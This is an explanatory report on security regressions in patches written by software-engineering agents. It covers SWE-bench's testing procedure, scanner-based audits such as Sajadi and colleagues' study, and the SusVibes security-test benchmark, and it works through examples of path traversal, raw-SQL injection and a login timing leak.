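# Security regressions in patches produced by software-engineering agents

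## How agent patches are tested, and what counts as a security regression

A software-engineering agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it read files, run commands and edit a repository. Given a bug report, the agent looks for the faulty code, changes it and submits a patch, which is the set of file changes it made. Researchers and companies mostly judge these patches by running tests, and a patch counts as a success if the bug is gone and nothing else the tests cover has broken. These tests rarely check whether an attacker could misuse the new code, so a patch can pass and still introduce a security regression, meaning that it leaves the software easier to attack than before.

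### One task from start to finish

The usual testing procedure comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks built from real changes to 12 open-source Python projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept, or "merge"). They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a GitHub issue (usually a bug report or a feature request), and that changed the project's test files, because those tests can be used to check an agent's patch.

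OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the task django-11099, from the web framework Django. Django accepted usernames ending in a line break because two validators compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. The developer's fix changed two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

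To turn a pull request like this into a task, Jimenez and colleagues split it into a test patch, containing the changes to test files, and a "gold patch", containing everything else, which serves as the reference solution. They then ran the edited test files without the gold patch and again with it. A test that failed without the gold patch and passed with it is a fail-to-pass test. For django-11099, at least one of these must submit a name with a trailing line break, because the fix changes nothing else about the validators. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which is meant to catch a fix that breaks something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

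The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood just before the developer's fix, but not the gold patch or these tests. The repositories average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. In a typical attempt, the agent searches for the validators, opens the file, edits the pattern, perhaps writes and runs a quick test, and submits.

The evaluation script then starts from a clean copy of the repository, installs it, adds the developer's test changes, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as failed. A patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, scores zero.

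The script runs only the test files that the developer's pull request edited. If an agent's patch breaks a security behaviour that is tested in another file, the result does not change. The pass-to-pass tests therefore cover only the behaviour tested in the edited files, which can be a small part of what the project normally checks.

### What the result decides

The most familiar use of this pass/fail result is the benchmark score, the percentage of tasks resolved. A project can also use it as a merge gate, running its tests automatically on each proposed patch and merging the ones that pass, with varying amounts of human review. A merge gate often runs more of the test suite than SWE-bench does, but it has no hidden fail-to-pass test for a bug that is still open. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) warn that an insecure repair can get through such a pipeline if it receives too little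 security review.

The test result can also be a training reward, the number that reinforcement learning assigns to an agent's attempt and trains the agent to increase. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an account of training an open software-engineering agent, the reward is 1 if the submitted patch passes all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, 0.5 if the patch passes but the agent ran out of time or steps before submitting, and 0 otherwise. *SWE-Universe* (2026) also uses the evaluation script's pass or fail result directly in training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a smaller training run of the same kind on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. A security regression that no test exercises does not change the score, the gate's outcome or the reward.

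### Where SWE-bench stands in 2026

Most scores published in recent years are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and removed the faulty ones. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of those 138.

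Most of those faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring an implementation detail that the issue never mentions. The tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developer made up, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

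The 59.4% is a share of the problems that models found hard, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. It still means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, are faulty. That is a lot for a benchmark on which the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Given only the identifier django-11099, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue text and the developer's fix word for word. OpenAI now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and the research institute Epoch AI labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

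The procedure is still used, although the dataset is no longer well regarded. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists successor benchmarks that extend the same kind of task to Java and other languages, to issues with screenshots and to feature requests. *SWE-Master* and *SWE-Universe*, which came out in the month of the audit, still report Verified scores.

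The audit has limited relevance to security because it looked for tests that reject good patches, while the concern here is tests that accept bad ones. Contamination might matter more. A model that has memorised the developer's fix will tend to reproduce its security properties, so agents could introduce fewer security regressions on SWE-bench than on unfamiliar code. The audit did not test this inference.

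### Comparing the code before and after

Human developers cause security regressions too. In *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) define regression vulnerabilities as those that a change introduces into a previously unaffected system. They traced 78 of them at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to 72 bug fixes. Developers had discussed the possible security impact in only 5 of the 72 bug reports. One fix landed in early January 2020, and the vulnerability it created was reported a month later.

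A security regression is a weakness that is present after an agent's patch but was absent before it, including the loss of an existing protection. Identifying one requires checking the code both before and after the patch, because checking only the patched code can show that it is insecure but not that the patch made it so.

An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose a web application lets users read files from an attachments folder:

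```python
def read_attachment(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[\w.-]+", name):
        raise ValueError("bad file name")
    return open(os.path.join(ATTACHMENTS, name)).read()
```

The pattern allows letters, digits, underscores, dots and hyphens. A user reports that opening files in subfolders, such as `2026/minutes.txt`, raises a "bad file name" error. The agent adds a slash to the permitted characters, changing the pattern to `[\w./-]+`. The fail-to-pass test opens `2026/minutes.txt` and now succeeds. The pass-to-pass tests, which check that `minutes.txt` still opens and that a name with a question mark still raises an error, also succeed.

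But the function now also accepts `../secrets.txt`, where `../` means "go up one folder", so a user can read files that were never attachments. The old pattern had blocked this, perhaps unintentionally. This weakness is called path traversal, and it is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types. A safe fix would work out the full path first and reject anything outside the attachments folder.

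The agent in the example removed a protection, a check that had kept dangerous input away from the line that opens the file. It left that line unchanged and added no dangerous operation. Real cases are often less clear-cut. Sajadi and colleagues describe a Django issue in which the agent framework OpenHands bypassed Django's database layer, which normally guards against malicious input, and wrote database queries by hand, putting field names straight into the query text. This change both removed a protection and added a SQL injection flaw (CWE-89). A repair can also simply delete a protection. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026), a study of language models repairing cloud configuration files, has a separate category for repairs that delete a security setting.

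A new flaw in added code is the more obvious kind of regression, and that code may be unrelated to the bug. In a case from *SecureVibeBench* (2025), a benchmark of coding agents, the developer's version called a library function to write its output. The agent's version first made sure the output folder existed, an unrequested step, by passing a `mkdir` command to the operating system's shell. If attackers can influence text that reaches a shell command, they may be able to run their own commands (CWE-78). The step's purpose was harmless, and a reviewer might even have welcomed it.

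A patch can also reopen a previously fixed vulnerability. Suppose that an agent rewrites the username pattern from django-11099 later for another reason and ends it with `$`, as most programmers would. The pattern would again accept usernames with a trailing line break. In principle this is the easiest regression to catch, because the original fix came with a test. In a SWE-bench-style evaluation, however, the test helps only if the script runs the file containing it.

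An old flaw that the patch leaves untouched is not a regression. If `read_attachment` had never checked its input and the agent's fix had left it that way, the function would be just as dangerous, but the patch would not have made it worse. Sajadi and colleagues call these "persisting" vulnerabilities and leave them out of their counts. The distinction is less clear when an agent copies existing code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found that agents wrote insecure code more often when similar code elsewhere in the repository was insecure. The agent did not cause the original flaw, but the copy counts as a regression because it is a new flaw in added code.

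It is debatable whether an insecure new feature counts as a security regression. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed an existing feature from a repository and asked agents to write it again from a description. Under a literal reading of the definition, an insecure version is a regression because the repository without the feature did not have the weakness. But that repository also had no secure version of the feature for the agent to make worse, so both readings are defensible. The choice matters mainly for interpreting results. A rate of insecure new features shows how agents handle security when they write from scratch, not how often their bug fixes make safe code insecure.

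### Scanners and security tests

The two main ways to automate the comparison are scanners and security tests. A scanner is a static-analysis tool, which looks for weaknesses in source code without running it. Bandit checks the structure of Python code for risky constructs. Semgrep matches patterns and can do some data tracking, and CodeQL follows untrusted input through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. A security test runs the code, tries a particular attack, and fails if the attack succeeds. For `read_attachment`, the test would put a file just outside the attachments folder, request it with `../`, and fail if the function returned the file's contents.

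Either method can make two kinds of error. A false alarm (false positive) is secure code judged insecure, and a miss (false negative) is insecure code judged secure. Scanners are notorious for false alarms because they flag code that looks risky whether or not an attacker could reach it. They also miss vulnerabilities their rules do not describe.

Security tests mostly have the opposite problem, which is that they miss vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues point out that a successful attack confirms a vulnerability, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack did not work. For example, the patched function still accepts an absolute path such as `/etc/passwd`, because Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder when the second part starts with a slash. The `../` test would not detect this. Tests can also raise false alarms. Zhao and colleagues took their tests from the commits that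 had fixed real vulnerabilities, and found that such a test can depend on how the developer wrote the fix, so that an equally secure alternative fails it. They checked all their security tests by hand and rewrote the ones with this fault.

Comparing scan results from before and after a patch can introduce errors. A scanner may detect that user input reaches the file-opening line in `read_attachment` but fail to account for the pattern check in front of it. It will then raise the same warning on both versions. The first warning is a false alarm and the second is correct, but the comparison treats them as one "persisting" finding, so the regression isn't counted. Renaming a file can cause the reverse error by making an old flaw look new, so Sajadi and colleagues record renamed files.

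The number of regressions also depends on how a study counts a check that applies to several parts of the same configuration. Agyekum and Santos define a regression as a scanner check that passed on one version and failed on the next. Suppose two storage buckets are both encrypted, and a repair removes encryption from one of them. The encryption check now passes for one bucket and fails for the other. Their standard rule counts this as a regression, but their strict rule does not, because it requires the check to fail everywhere. Under the standard rule, 13.8% of their scenarios have at least one regression, compared with 3.3% under the strict rule. They regard the lower figure as the defensible one because they attribute most of the difference to an artefact of configurations with several resources. That may be right on the whole, but the strict rule misses the real loss of encryption in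 the two-bucket example.

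## Scanning SWE-bench patches for new vulnerabilities

Scanners are practical to run on thousands of patches, so they can give a first estimate of how often ordinary bug fixes introduce weaknesses. In the largest such audit, Sajadi and colleagues scanned patches for all 2,294 SWE-bench test issues and another 19,000 issues that the benchmark's makers released as training data. Their paper first appeared in 2025 as *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* and reported that a language model introduced "nearly 9x" more vulnerabilities than developers did. The current version, *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, replaces the earlier figures and adds two more systems and a manual inspection of the findings that passed the automatic filter.

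### How the audit worked

The developers' patches are the fixes the projects merged. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, wrote patches for all 21,294 issues, and GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2026, wrote patches for the test issues. Neither model ran as an agent. Llama, for example, received the issue text and the exact files the developer had edited, and answered with complete new versions of those files. It couldn't search the repository or run code.

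To study agents, Sajadi and colleagues used already published patches for the test issues from four frameworks, because running agents on the 19,000 training issues would have been too expensive (over $13,000 for AutoCodeRover, one of the cheaper designs). The frameworks were OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, SWE-agent and HoneyComb. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and SWE-agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

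The audit saved every file that a patch modified, both before and after applying the patch. It then scanned both versions with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL and kept only the findings that were new in the patched version. Of those, it kept the ones that at least two of the three scanners reported in the same file.

The first author then read the remaining findings. He assumed an attacker could control the input to the function, and he kept a finding unless he saw adequate validation inside the function or on the path to the dangerous line. He dropped findings in test files, throwaway scripts and bundled third-party code. He also dropped warnings about weak hash functions where the hash was used for something other than security, such as labelling a file by its contents.

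Sajadi and colleagues call the resulting counts conservative. That is fair for detection, since the inspector never sees a real flaw that only one scanner recognises. But the assumption about attackers admits flaws that no outsider could reach in practice, so the counts could be higher or lower than the number of exploitable vulnerabilities.

### What the counts can support

Sajadi and colleagues publish counts. The last column below converts them to rates by dividing the number of affected issues by the number scanned. The brackets hold exact 95% binomial intervals, roughly the range of underlying rates consistent with each count.

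| Patches by | Issues scanned | Findings after the vote | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Affected issues | Affected issues per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 185 | 135 | 131 | 6.2 (5.1–7.3) |
| Developers | 21,294 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 0.6 (0.3–1.0) |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 195 | 44 | 11 | 4.8 (2.4–8.6) |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 3.5 (1.5–6.9) |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 54 | 4 | 4 | 1.7 (0.5–4.5) |
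| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.3 (0.3–3.8) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.3 (0.3–3.8) |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1–3.1) |
| Developers | 2,294 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1–3.1) |

On the full dataset, Llama's rate is 11 times the developers' rate, with an interval of about 6 to 20 times, and chance cannot explain the difference. Llama was used as a standalone model, though, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the rate for agents.

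The test issues provide much less evidence. OpenHands has 11 affected issues and the developers have 2. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. That would be significant by the usual standard if it were the only comparison, but it is the most striking of six comparisons with the developers, so it needs to meet a stricter threshold of about 0.8%. The OpenHands result is therefore only suggestive. SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover, GPT-5.4 nano and HoneyComb each have between two and four affected issues, which is consistent with the developers' rate but also with a rate three times as high.

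Settling this with data of the same kind would take more issues than SWE-bench contains. A study would need about 27,000 issues in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the developers' test-set rate.

The counts of confirmed vulnerabilities, 44 against 2, are a poor basis for comparison because 35 of OpenHands' 44 lie in three issues, two from Django and one from the testing tool pytest. On one of the Django issues, OpenHands submitted a diff of more than 500,000 lines. Findings in a patch like that are not independent, since one bad decision can produce dozens of them. Without the three issues, OpenHands would have 8 affected issues, the same number as Llama on the test set, and the difference from the developers would no longer be significant (p is about 0.11).

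These patches are real submissions, so any account of what OpenHands produces should include them. There is a better case for leaving them out when the question is what ends up in released software, since a maintainer would probably not merge half a million lines to close one ticket.

Agents also leave stray files in the repository. Of OpenHands' 195 findings after the vote, 12 were in test files, 35 were in scripts it had written to reproduce the bug, and 75 were in packages or tool files it had placed in the repository while working. Without the manual inspection, an audit would have counted all of these as vulnerabilities in the project.

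The agents' results should also not be compared with Llama's overall rate of 6.2 per 1,000, because the agents worked only on issues from the 12 test projects. Llama's rate was about 6.5 per 1,000 on the training issues and 3.5 on the test issues. That gap could be partly luck, but the test projects may also offer fewer chances to write dangerous code.

### Where the elevenfold gap comes from

Before the vote, there was almost no gap between Llama and the developers. Llama's patches raised 1,440 new scanner alerts and the developers' patches raised 1,398. The vote then kept 185 of Llama's and 17 of the developers', and the inspection removed about a quarter of each. (The separate figures that the paper gives for Bandit do not add up to its totals, so the raw alert counts need some caution.)

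The obvious explanation is that the vote filtered out false positives. Bandit raises most of the alerts in both Llama's code and the developers' code, and it flags even ordinary `assert` statements. Semgrep reported 323 new findings in Llama's code and only 9 in the developers' code. If Bandit's alerts on the developers' code were mostly false positives, Semgrep would rarely report the same problems, which matches the data.

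Alternatively, the vote may have discarded real flaws, and more of them in developers' patches. Sajadi and colleagues checked for this by examining 60 discarded warnings, 20 from each scanner. Six pointed to insecure code that the patch had added, and four of those six were in developers' patches.

The ratio depends heavily on how many of the discarded alerts, which nobody read, were real. If one in ten were real for both Llama and the developers, Llama would gain about 125 vulnerabilities and the developers about 138, and the ratio would fall from 11 to under 2. The sample can't support this as an estimate, because it takes equal numbers of alerts from each scanner although Bandit produced most of the alerts overall, and Sajadi and colleagues warn against estimating a miss rate from it.

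There is still good reason to think part of the gap is real. The vote applies the same rules to everyone's code, and for some dangerous constructions, such as Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code, at least two of the scanners have a rule. If developers had used `eval()` carelessly as often as Llama did, the scanners would have caught them too. The audit confirmed eval injection (CWE-95) in 39 of Llama's findings and one of the developers'. The factor of 11 is therefore believable for the kinds of flaws that two scanners can detect, but the audit doesn't establish the ratio for other kinds.

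### The kinds of flaws

Command injection (CWE-78), in which outside text reaches a shell command, was the most common type in Llama's patches, with 79 findings. Eval injection was second, followed by insecure deserialization (CWE-502) with 17 and path traversal with 14. In insecure deserialization, a program loads stored data in a format that can carry executable code. Scanners can attach several CWE numbers to one finding, so these figures overlap.

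The agents' flaws look similar. OpenHands had 10 cases of command injection, 8 of eval injection and 6 of insecure deserialization, and SWE-agent had two of each. The developers' 12 flaws also included command injection and path traversal, as well as insecure temporary files and badly set permissions. No agent's finding matched a developer's in type, file and issue, so the agents were not simply repeating the developers' mistakes on those tasks.

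Two of Llama's patches illustrate the labels. In one, for the quantum computing library Qiskit, Llama used `eval()` to turn user-supplied text into a Python function. The developers' code strictly cleans the text first. Without that cleaning, anyone who can supply the text can run any code.

The other patch answered a request for better password hashing but would have made the software less secure. The project already had a hasher based on Argon2, an algorithm designed to make guessing passwords take a lot of time and computing resources. Llama wrote a new hasher around SHA-256 instead of upgrading the existing one. SHA-256 is fast to compute, which lets attackers guess passwords quickly. Llama also added a password check that uses MD5, which is even weaker.

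The scanners could detect the flaw in the password example because the weak replacement has a recognisable name, but a patch that loosens a check leaves no such trace. The `read_attachment` function in the previous section became unsafe when a slash was added to a list of permitted characters, and there is no obvious reason for Bandit or Semgrep to flag a slash. Even if CodeQL flagged it, it would be outvoted two to one. The audit's list of common CWE types therefore partly reflects what these scanners agree on, and it probably underrepresents lost protections.

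### A Django fix that fell back on raw SQL

The database case from the previous section shows how such a regression comes about and how much one must assume to apply the inspection rule.

The issue was that Django produced invalid SQL for certain constraint expressions. A constraint is a rule about the data, for example that no two rows may have the same name and city. Before saving a new row, Django checks the constraint by querying for an existing row that would conflict with the new one. It normally builds this query through its own database layer.

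OpenHands replaced this with a query that it put together as text. Its code went through the fields in the constraint and wrote a condition for each one using the line `conditions.append(f"{qn(field_name)} = %s")`. It joined the conditions with `AND`, pasted the result into a `SELECT` statement and sent that to the database. For the name-and-city rule, the query would look something like this:

```sql
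SELECT 1 FROM shops WHERE "name" = %s AND "city" = %s LIMIT 1
```

The `%s` markers are safe because the database driver fills them in separately and treats a malicious value as data, not as part of the command. The column names lack this protection because the code has already pasted them into the command. Bandit and Semgrep both flagged this as SQL injection, and the inspection did not rule it out.

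Sajadi and colleagues illustrate the attack with a constraint on a field called `name); DROP TABLE users; --`, meant to end the query early and delete a table. This example would probably fail. In Django code, `qn` usually stands for the function that puts quotation marks around a column name. If it does so here, the database would treat the whole string as a column name and report an error. An attacker would have to include a quotation mark in the name to break out of the quoting, and the function does not prevent this in the versions of Django that SWE-bench covers.

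Whether this can be exploited depends mainly on who chooses the field name. Programmers normally write constraints into the application's own source code, so an outsider could exploit this only in an application that built constraints from user input, which would be unusual. The finding still counts because the audit's rule is to assume that the attacker controls the input.

A reviewer should still reject the patch, because Django's developers can't know what every application will pass to the framework. The agent replaced a guarded code path with an unguarded one to fix a formatting problem. But the audit's "confirmed vulnerability" label covers both cases like this one and cases that any website visitor could exploit, and its totals don't separate them.

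### Patches that touch many files

The most consistent difference between vulnerable patches and the rest is that the vulnerable ones change more files. Llama's vulnerable patches changed 1.7 files on average, compared with 1.3 for all its patches. For SWE-agent the averages were 5.8 and 3.0, and for GPT-5.4 nano 2.0 and 1.0. AutoCodeRover and HoneyComb show the same pattern by small margins, based on three and two vulnerable patches respectively. OpenHands had by far the largest gap, averaging 344 files for vulnerable patches and 11 for all patches.

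Those OpenHands averages mostly reflect a few enormous patches. Eleven patches averaging 344 files add up to nearly 3,800 files, about 15% of all the files OpenHands touched across 2,294 issues. Llama's result is based on far more cases, but the effect is small. If a vulnerable patch and any patch are drawn at random, the probability that the vulnerable one has more files is only 20 percentage points higher than the probability that it has fewer.

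None of this shows that editing more files makes a patch less secure. At any given error rate, a patch that edits more files has more chances to contain a flaw, and as Sajadi and colleagues note, larger or more heavily edited files also give two scanners more chances to agree. The task itself is another likely cause. Llama received the files that the developer had edited, so its file count largely reflects how many files the developer's fix needed to change. Fixes that span many files may be harder to get right, whoever writes them.

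Sajadi and colleagues suggest that teams try capping the size of a diff or the number of files an agent may change, but say that someone should first test whether this helps. A test would give the same agent the same issues with and without the cap. If the link between larger changes and vulnerabilities comes from the tasks themselves, a cap would mostly stop the agent from finishing the hard ones.

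The other risk factors are weaker. Llama's vulnerable patches contained fewer lines of code than its patches in general (1,740 against 2,218), but figures that large suggest a count of whole files rather than edits, so the difference may reflect the projects more than the changes. Issues behind Llama's vulnerable patches were less likely to include a code snippet (47% against 59%), but Sajadi and colleagues rate this association as negligible. Only 40 of the 101 bug reports behind Llama's vulnerable patches described the expected behaviour, but they labelled only the reports that had led to vulnerable patches, so there is no comparison group. Project size, code complexity and the number of contributors showed no significant correlation with the number of vulnerabilities.

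### Whether the vulnerable patches passed the tests

Sajadi and colleagues scanned every patch the systems submitted, whether or not it passed the issue tests. Most of the agents' patches failed, with OpenHands resolving 29% of the test issues, AutoCodeRover 25% and HoneyComb 22%. Regressions matter most in patches that pass, but the study does not report how many of the vulnerable patches passed.

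Between zero and 1.6% of OpenHands' successful patches could therefore contain a confirmed vulnerability. Its 29% comes to about 674 resolved issues, and the upper figure assumes that all 11 of its vulnerable patches were among them, while the lower assumes that all 11 failed. These are guesses, but the half-million-line diff might well have broken something and failed, while the raw SQL patch looks like the kind that could pass.

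It also skews the comparison with developers. Every developer patch for the test issues passes the tests by design, while the agents' patches include abandoned and broken attempts. Some of the difference between OpenHands and the developers could come from comparing failed work with finished work. The agents' patches and test results are public, so matching them against the audit's list of vulnerable patches would take little work.

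Two other studies considered only patches that pass. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (Chen and Jiang, 2024) scanned all the successful patches, about 1,640, from the ten best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in August 2024 with SonarQube, a widely used static-analysis tool. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in these patches or in the developers' patches.

Zero in 1,640 would put the rate below about 2 per 1,000 if SonarQube could reliably detect vulnerabilities in these projects. It also found none in the same files before the patches, although the projects include a large web framework. Those files may have been clean, but with no detections in either scan, the results don't show that SonarQube would have detected a vulnerability if there had been one. The study did not plant known flaws to test this.

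Chen and Jiang offer more insight into why the tests might miss a regression. Gru, the top agent on their list, changed the same files as the developer in 87% of its successful patches, but the same functions in only 24%. Tests written for the developer's fix may run very little of the code changed by an agent that solves the problem somewhere else. They also found that SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 640 additional files behind across 459 patches, while the developers' 500 patches added one file. This is consistent with the clutter that Sajadi and colleagues had to remove by hand.

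### Newer models

No independent replication of the audit appears to exist as of October 2026, and scans of newer models' patches are scarce. The closest work is *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Linköping University. It compares Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2. It builds on the group's earlier *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), which ran 46 CodeQL security queries on SWE-agent's patches and used the developers' patches as a baseline.

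All four models ran in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench, with a spending limit of $0.50 per issue. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues kept the 453 patches that passed the issue tests and ran CodeQL on the whole repository before and after applying each one. This is better than scanning only the changed files, because a patch can expose a weakness in a file it doesn't change.

Between 5% and 15% of each model's patches left the repository with more CodeQL findings than before. The query set covers reliability and maintainability as well as security, and most of the findings were not about security. The most frequent were problems such as circular imports between modules. Few security rules appear among the common findings, and the study gives no separate rate for security findings.

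Developers did far worse by this measure, with 50.5% of their patches adding findings, the reverse of the ranking in the audit. But moving a function can make CodeQL report an old finding at a new location, and the total mixes trivial findings with serious ones, so this result doesn't show that developers write less secure code than Claude. A before-and-after scan can favour either side, depending on which findings it counts.

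The comparison between model generations found no improvement, but it had little chance of detecting one because so few pairs of patches differed. On issues that both Claude models solved, 66 of 71 pairs had the same net change in findings, as did 52 of 56 pairs for DeepSeek. Even if all five differing Claude pairs had favoured Opus 4.6, the result would not have been statistically significant. The study therefore leaves open whether newer models introduce fewer vulnerabilities, and its sample covers only issues that the older models could already solve.

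Sun, Ståhl and colleagues attribute the shortage of security findings to the tasks and warn against reading it as a sign that the patches are safe. Most SWE-bench issues concern things like a wrong label on a chart or an incorrect result from an algebra routine, which offer little to an attacker. Rates are much higher on tasks chosen for their security relevance. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) confirmed insecure code that passed functional checks in 170 of 1,030 runs with GPT-4o-mini, although in about half of those cases the agent had left out a protection rather than added a flaw. The SWE-bench rates of a few per thousand reflect the mix of work in a dozen mature Python projects, so a team whose agents mostly edit login pages and file uploads should expect a higher rate.

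## Running security tests on agent code in real repositories

Some benchmarks run security tests on the agent's code instead of scanning it, often using tests that a project's developers wrote after someone found a real vulnerability. These benchmarks find far more insecure code than the SWE-bench scan did.

Zhao and colleagues presented the SusVibes benchmark in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has 186 tasks from 100 Python projects and covers 79 CWE types. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and barely reviews what the agent writes.

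### Turning a vulnerability fix into a feature request

Each task starts from a commit (a saved change to a project's code) that fixed a known vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues collected about 20,000 of these fixes from existing datasets. Roughly 2,000 were in Python projects, and about 450 of those were written for a recent enough version of Python and changed the project's tests. The tests included with each fix serve as the security tests.

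The next step is to go back to the version just before the fix, where the feature works but is vulnerable. An agent deletes the feature from that version, along with enough surrounding code to include every line the fix later changes. A second agent reads the deleted code and writes a GitHub-style request for the missing feature, and is told not to mention security. Since the deleted code is the vulnerable version, the request can't reveal the fix.

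A request written this way could be unfair, because the fix might do something that nobody would infer from it. A third agent therefore checks that the request justifies each line of the developers' secure version. If any line isn't justified, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

Zhao and colleagues then run the tests on three versions of the code and keep a task only if it produces this pattern:

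| Version of the code | Functional tests alone | Functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Vulnerable, before the fix | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed | Pass | Pass |

The top row confirms that the feature is missing, the middle row confirms that the security tests detect a flaw that the functional tests miss, and the bottom row confirms that at least one solution passes all the tests. Of about 420 candidate tasks, 200 had a working test environment and matched this pattern. Five software engineers then reviewed the security tests by hand, which left 186 tasks.

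Running the tests on these three versions can't show whether the tests accept secure solutions that differ from the developers' fix. Before making revisions, the reviewers judged that 44% of the security tests might reject some of these solutions.

### Results for twelve agent set-ups

Zhao and colleagues tested three agent frameworks, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Anthropic's Claude Code, each with four models. FuncPass is the percentage of all tasks whose first solution passes the functional tests, and SecPass is the percentage of all tasks whose first solution passes both the functional and the security tests. Each cell below gives FuncPass, then SecPass.

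| Framework | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest FuncPass, with working solutions for 106 of the 186 tasks. Only 22 of those solutions passed the security tests, so 79% were insecure. With 106 solutions, the margin of error puts that share between about 70% and 86%. Across the other set-ups, the insecure share ranges from 59% to 86%.

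The table is less useful for ranking models by security. Zhao and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro the most secure model. On tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any one framework, so the difference amounts to a handful of solutions. Comparisons by type of weakness are even less reliable, because the 186 tasks cover 79 types, with two or three tasks per type on average.

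The results also bear on whether changes to many files are riskier, which the SWE-bench scan did not settle. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had a SecPass of 15.4% on tasks where the reference solution edits one file, and about 3% to 4% where it edits more than one. Most of that drop comes from solutions that don't work. Of the working solutions, 67 of the 87 for single-file tasks were insecure, compared with 17 of the 19 for the other tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

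### A password check that returns too quickly

One of the insecure solutions concerns Django's login code. The task is to write a function called `verify_password()`, which compares a typed password with the stored hash. Password hashing is slow by design, so the time a login attempt takes can reveal whether the server did any hashing.

Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners sign in through another service. The function should reject any password for these accounts. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that rejects it immediately, while Django's fixed version does some hashing first. In simplified form:

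```python
# The agent's version
if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
    return False

# The fixed version
if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
    make_password(random_text)  # only to use up the normal time
    return False
```

Both versions return the correct answer, so both pass the functional tests. The difference matters because Django also hashes the typed password when the username doesn't exist. With the agent's version, an attacker can infer from an unusually fast rejection that the account is real. Attackers can collect valid usernames this way, then target them with phishing or passwords stolen from other sites.

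This is a small leak compared with reading arbitrary files, and it exposes only accounts without a usable password. Zhao and colleagues also describe some worse cases. In the content management system Wagtail, OpenHands with the same model copied link addresses into web pages without checking them, so someone with an editor's account could save a link that runs a script in an administrator's browser. In a library that manages login sessions, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro stored a session's maximum age but never compared it with the actual age, so a stolen login cookie would keep working long after it should have expired.

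In each case, the agent left out a protection that wasn't in the request. The benchmark includes these tasks because the developers had once made the same mistakes.

### Whether security warnings help

In all the main runs, the prompt included the instruction to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities", so the 79.3% is the rate for agents given a general security reminder.

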